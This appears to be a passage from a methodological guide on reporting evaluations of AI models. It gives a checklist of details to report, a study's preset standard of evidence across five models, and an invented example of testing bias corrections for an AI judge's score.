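- **Model version.** Give the exact identifier and the dates of the calls. Slama and colleagues withheld the names of their five models, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same ones.
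- **Access route.** Name the interface or product, and include the system prompt and sampling settings.
- **Reasoning actually used.** Report the number of reasoning tokens on each call as well as the requested setting.
- **Tests of the correction.** State which of the four tests the evaluator ran, including any that the correction failed.
- **Failure condition.** State the result that would count as failure, and fix it before collecting the data.

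Slama and colleagues set their standard of evidence in advance. They would count an effect in fewer than two of the five models as no evidence that it was general, two as weak evidence, three as moderate, and four or more as strong. Two models were more accurate for preferred recipients, so they rated the evidence for a general effect as weak.

For the four-model design, an evaluator might decide that a correction fails if it keeps less than 80% of the planted preference's effect on the score, or if the habit moves the score by more than 0.05. In the invented example, the preference raised the score by 0.23 without the habit. Averaging the two orders would pass because it keeps 83% of that increase and the habit moves the score by −0.04. Batch calibration would fail because it keeps none of the increase, and the uncorrected score would fail both criteria.
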